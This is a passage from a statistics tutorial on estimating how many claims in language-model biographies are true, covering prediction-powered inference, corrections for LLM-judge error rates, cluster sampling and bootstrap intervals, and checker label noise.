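the mean score plus the mean of truth minus score. Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, points out that survey statisticians have had the same formula since 1976. Angelopoulos and colleagues mention this ancestry themselves, and their main addition was to extend the idea to medians, regression coefficients and other quantities.

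### Why the scores need not be calibrated

Because the checked claims are a random sample, the expected difference between truth and score is the same among them as among all the claims. Therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat\theta] = \mathbb{E}[S] + \big(\mathbb{E}[Y] - \mathbb{E}[S]\big) = \mathbb{E}[Y].$$

The scores cancel out, however overconfident they are and however strongly the claims depend on one another. But the correction applies only to the average, so it doesn't show which claims are false or how far a particular biography is from 76%.

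Unless the checked claims were selected at random, they show very little about the rest. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) works out what can be concluded from the verdicts alone. In our example, 152 claims are known to be true and 48 are known to be false, so the share true among all 2,000 could be anything from 7.6% to 97.6%, including 95%.

Reviewers often check the lowest-scoring claims because those seem most likely to be wrong. This is a good way to find errors, but it can give the wrong correction for an average. In the earlier batch of 100 claims, 12 of the 20 claims scored 0.60 were true, so a reviewer who checked only those 20 would have found no over-confidence, although scores across the whole batch were 0.135 too high on average.

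### When the scores add nothing

If the claims are independent and the unchecked ones far outnumber the checked ones, the corrected average has variance of about $\mathrm{Var}(Y-S)/n$. The share of checked claims that are true, which ignores the scores, has variance $\mathrm{Var}(Y)/n$. If every claim scores 0.95, the two estimates are identical, and the scores of the 1,800 unchecked claims add no information.

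Scores that vary can help or hurt, since

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y-S) = \mathrm{Var}(Y) + \mathrm{Var}(S) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(Y,S).$$

The correction improves on the checked sample alone only if the covariance is more than half of $\mathrm{Var}(S)$. This means that when the score rises by 10 points, the share of claims that are true must rise by more than 5 points on average. In the batch of 100 claims, it rises by only 4.7. The variance per checked claim is 0.211 with the scores and 0.210 without them, so the scores make the estimate very slightly worse.

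A tuned version, PPI++, avoids this by giving the scores a weight $\lambda$:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \bar Y_C + \lambda\,\big(\bar S_{\text{all}} - \bar S_C\big),$$

where $\bar Y_C$ and $\bar S_C$ are averages over the checked claims. A weight of 0 ignores the scores, and a weight of 1 gives the original formula. The best weight for our batch is about 0.47, which lowers the variance to 0.206. That saves only about four labels in 200, because the scores barely separate true claims from false ones. Choi and colleagues also note that with few labels, estimating the weight can itself add substantial uncertainty.

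### Correcting a language model's verdicts

Much of the recent work applies the estimator to language models that judge answers. The judge's verdict, 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect, takes the place of the score. The main alternative is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which comes from medical testing and uses the judge's error rates. If the judge accepts a share $\hat p$ of all answers, a share $q_1$ of the correct ones, and rejects a share $q_0$ of the incorrect ones, the estimated share correct is

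$$\frac{\hat p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}.$$

The judge described earlier, which accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones, accepted 84% of a batch in which 90% were correct. The formula recovers the true 90%, since $(0.84 - 0.30)/0.60 = 0.90$. But dividing by 0.60 magnifies any error in the estimated rates, and a judge that was worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones would magnify it more, because the denominator would be smaller.

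*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that in large samples the prediction-powered estimate has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen estimate. It also proves that, for yes-or-no verdicts, the tuned version does as well as any estimator can without further assumptions.

Choi and colleagues had eight models judge one another's answers, and asked whether estimating a judge's error rates would take fewer human labels than checking random answers directly. It did for only 6 of 56 pairs on the MMLU-Pro exam and for none on a multimodal exam. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but correcting its verdicts would have taken four times as many labels as direct checking. These results are for the Rogan–Gladen formula, however. In large samples, the tuned estimate can't do worse than the checked answers alone, although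 a weak judge will add little.

Each model also needs its own correction, because a shared one can hide differences between models, as it can with calibrated averages. Mozer shows that more labels cannot reduce the bias from a shared correction. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a worse case. On biology questions, the judges separated right answers from wrong ones much better for Qwen 2.5 7B than for Gemma 3 12B. When one model's error rates were used for both, the estimated difference between the models was confident but had the wrong sign.

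### Check a few claims in many responses

The 200 checked claims could be all the claims in ten biographies or two claims from each of the hundred. Both designs give an unbiased estimate if the selection is random, but their precision differs greatly. With the variance formula from earlier and a correlation of 0.3 within biographies:

| Checked claims | Worth in independent claims | Standard error | 95% interval |
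|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 in each of 10 biographies | 30 | 0.078 | 0.61 to 0.91 |
| 2 in each of 100 biographies | 154 | 0.034 | 0.69 to 0.83 |

These figures describe what the model would do over many biographies. If we want just the share true among these 2,000 claims, the standard errors are 0.074 and 0.024, because checking some claims in every biography removes the sampling error from our choice of biographies.

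Broska and Howes (2026), in *Cluster-Robust Prediction-Powered Inference*, tested the same choice on Japanese television news. People had marked whether the prime minister appeared in each of 67,062 frames from 2,266 broadcasts, and a face-recognition system supplied the predictions. Frames from one broadcast had a correlation of 0.71. Broska and Howes hid most of the human labels, estimated the prime minister's share of screen time (10.9%), and repeated this 2,500 times for each design. With 5% of frames labelled, the typical errors in percentage points were:

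| | Whole broadcasts labelled | Labels spread over broadcasts |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled frames only | 3.18 | 0.88 |
| With the tuned correction | 1.36 | 0.73 |

Labelling frames from many broadcasts gave a better estimate, even without predictions, than labelling whole broadcasts and using predictions. But once people had labelled at least half of the frames, concentrating the labels in whole broadcasts raised the error by at most 7%.

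The correction helped far more when whole broadcasts were labelled because we can use predictions to see how the labelled broadcasts differ from the rest. For example, claims about the famous and obscure people from earlier have calibrated scores of 0.95 and 0.57, respectively. If we check ten whole biographies, we may by chance get seven famous people, but we can see the imbalance by comparing their scores with those of the other 90 biographies. The correction halves the standard error, from 0.066 to 0.033. If we instead check two claims in every biography, there is no imbalance to correct, and the standard error is 0.033 with or without the scores.

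When responses differ in length, weighting each checked claim by the length of its response corrects the estimate. In the earlier example of short and long responses, checking two claims per response without weighting would give an estimate of 80% true, but the share over all claims is 75%.

We can also use the scores to choose the sample. Choi and colleagues divided GPT-5.5's exam answers into bands by stated confidence and drew random answers from each band. With 200 labels, the typical error was 2.46 percentage points when each band's sample was proportional to its size, compared with about 2.8 for a simple random sample. Drawing equally from every band raised the error to 4.56 points, because most answers were in a few bands and those bands got too few labels. The scores don't have to be calibrated, since they only sort the answers into groups.

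### Splitting by response

People who fit a correction to checked claims usually set some of those claims aside to test it. They should keep all the claims from a response together, either for fitting or for testing. If claims from one biography are used for both, a correction can score well on the test because it is overfitted to that biography.

Suppose every biography is entirely right or entirely wrong, and its 20 claims share a score that no other biography has. Histogram binning with very narrow bins, fitted to half of the claims in each biography, would assign 1 to claims in the right biographies and 0 to claims in the wrong ones. On the other half of the claims, the ECE and Brier score would both be 0. On new biographies that fell into those bins, the Brier score would be about 0.36, twice what it would be if every claim were scored 0.76.

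A single temperature can't memorise biographies, but a test that splits the data by claim still misses some of its error. If the batch happens to contain unusually accurate biographies, the claims in both halves will be unusually accurate, and the test won't show that the temperature is too low for the next batch.

Sometimes even the response is too small a unit. When Zhang and Martinez sampled items to test judges, they took at most one response per question, because two responses to the same question are not independent. Two biographies of the same person should likewise stay on the same side of the split.

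The prediction-powered estimate also assumes that nobody used the checked claims to produce the scores. If we fit Platt scaling to the 200 checked claims and then use the same claims for the correction, the intercept makes their mean of truth minus score 0, so the correction is always 0. Cross-fitting avoids this and still uses every label. We divide the responses into, say, five groups, recalibrate each group's scores with a rule fitted to the other four, and compute truth minus score from the recalibrated scores.

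### Resampling whole responses

In the television study, the standard prediction-powered 95% intervals, which treat frames as independent, contained the true value in only 25% to 54% of trials. Broska and Howes derived a formula that allows any dependence within a broadcast, and its intervals contained the true value in 93% to 95% of trials in all but one setting. For scores that are all equal, it reduces to

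$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{g}\Big(\sum_{j \in C_g}(Y_j - S_j - \bar D)\Big)^2},$$

where $C_g$ is the set of checked claims in response $g$ and $\bar D$ is the mean of all the differences. The formula adds the differences within each response before squaring them, so errors that occur together count for more.

The *cluster bootstrap* gives similar intervals by simulation and works for almost any statistic:

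1. Draw 100 responses at random from the 100, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Keep all the claims of each drawn response, checked and unchecked.
3. Recompute the corrected average, refitting any correction that used these claims.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Resampling single claims would give a standard error of about 0.03 for both of our designs, which is far too small for the design with ten whole biographies. To compare two models on the same questions, Fiedler resamples questions and keeps both models' answers to each question together.

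The same procedure works for ECE, but resampling adds to ECE's existing upward bias. If the scores of the 100 claims from earlier were calibrated, their ECE would average 0.047, but the ECE of the bootstrap samples would average about 0.07. The interval therefore tends to be too high when the scores are nearly calibrated, and it almost never includes 0. The signed difference between the mean score and the share of claims that are true doesn't have this problem, so it is a better basis for testing whether scores are too high overall.

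Neither method works well with only a few responses. When about 15 of the broadcasts from one period had labels, Broska and Howes's intervals for the difference between periods contained the true value only 81% of the time. An interval based on ten whole biographies is probably too narrow as well. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022), a guide for economists, also notes that this approach assumes we know which observations belong together. If 30 biographies repeat an error from the same web page, treating them as independent will again make the interval too narrow.

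### What the labels cost

Labels cost money, but a few are enough to detect a large error. Checking one claim in each of 50 biographies gives a standard error of 0.06, so an estimate of 0.76 would rule out 0.95.

A stronger objection is that spreading the checks is inefficient, because a checker has to identify the person and find sources for every new biography. Suppose this takes $F$ minutes per biography and each claim takes another $c$ minutes. For a fixed amount of time, the best number of claims per biography is

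$$m = \sqrt{\frac{F}{c}\cdot\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}.$$

If each biography takes 10 minutes plus 2 minutes per claim checked, and the correlation ρ is 0.3, the best number of claims to check per biography is 3.4. In ten hours, a checker could do 12 whole biographies (240 claims), with a standard error of 0.071, or four claims in each of 33 biographies (132 claims), with a standard error of 0.051. The second option gives a more precise estimate from fewer claims. If ρ were only 0.05, the best number would be about ten.

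### Checkers make mistakes

The estimator treats the checker's verdicts as the truth. In *HIVE* (2026), two people agreed in 94% of 120 cases on whether an answer was correct, and automatic labels matched the final human labels in 92.5%. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) reports that a language model checking atomic facts was 92% accurate for short answers and 94% for long ones.

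As we saw, even random errors distort the share marked true. With 5% of verdicts wrong in each direction, a true share of 76% becomes 73.4%. Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, show that such errors also bias ECE, that neither more claims nor a majority vote generally removes the bias, and that fitting a correction to faulty labels can make the scores worse. When the error rates are known, they replace each verdict $A$ (1 or 0) with

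$$\frac{A-a}{b-a},$$

where the checker accepts a share $b$ of true claims and a share $a$ of false ones. Here the average becomes $(0.734 - 0.05)/0.90 = 0.76$. The method assumes that the error rates don't depend on the score.

That assumption fails when the checker makes the same mistakes as the model. Suppose the checker accepts every true claim but also half of the false ones. The share marked true is then 88%, and the correction is −0.07 instead of −0.19. Checking more claims only narrows the interval around the wrong number. A second checker that makes the same mistakes adds little information, like the judges with correlated errors described earlier. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) recommends that reports based on language-model judges include an estimate of how dependent the errors are.

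Checking against documents should weaken this dependence. In *IUQ* (2026), for example, GPT-4o labels claims after a search program has retrieved relevant Wikipedia passages, so it doesn't have to rely on memory. A more reliable remedy is to have a language model check all 2,000 claims and people recheck a random 200. The model's verdicts then replace the scores in the prediction-powered formula, and any misconceptions it shares with the writing model cancel out of the average, as over-confidence did. The people's own mistakes remain. For example, they will mark a false claim true if they consult the same wrong Wikipedia article that the writing model learned it from.
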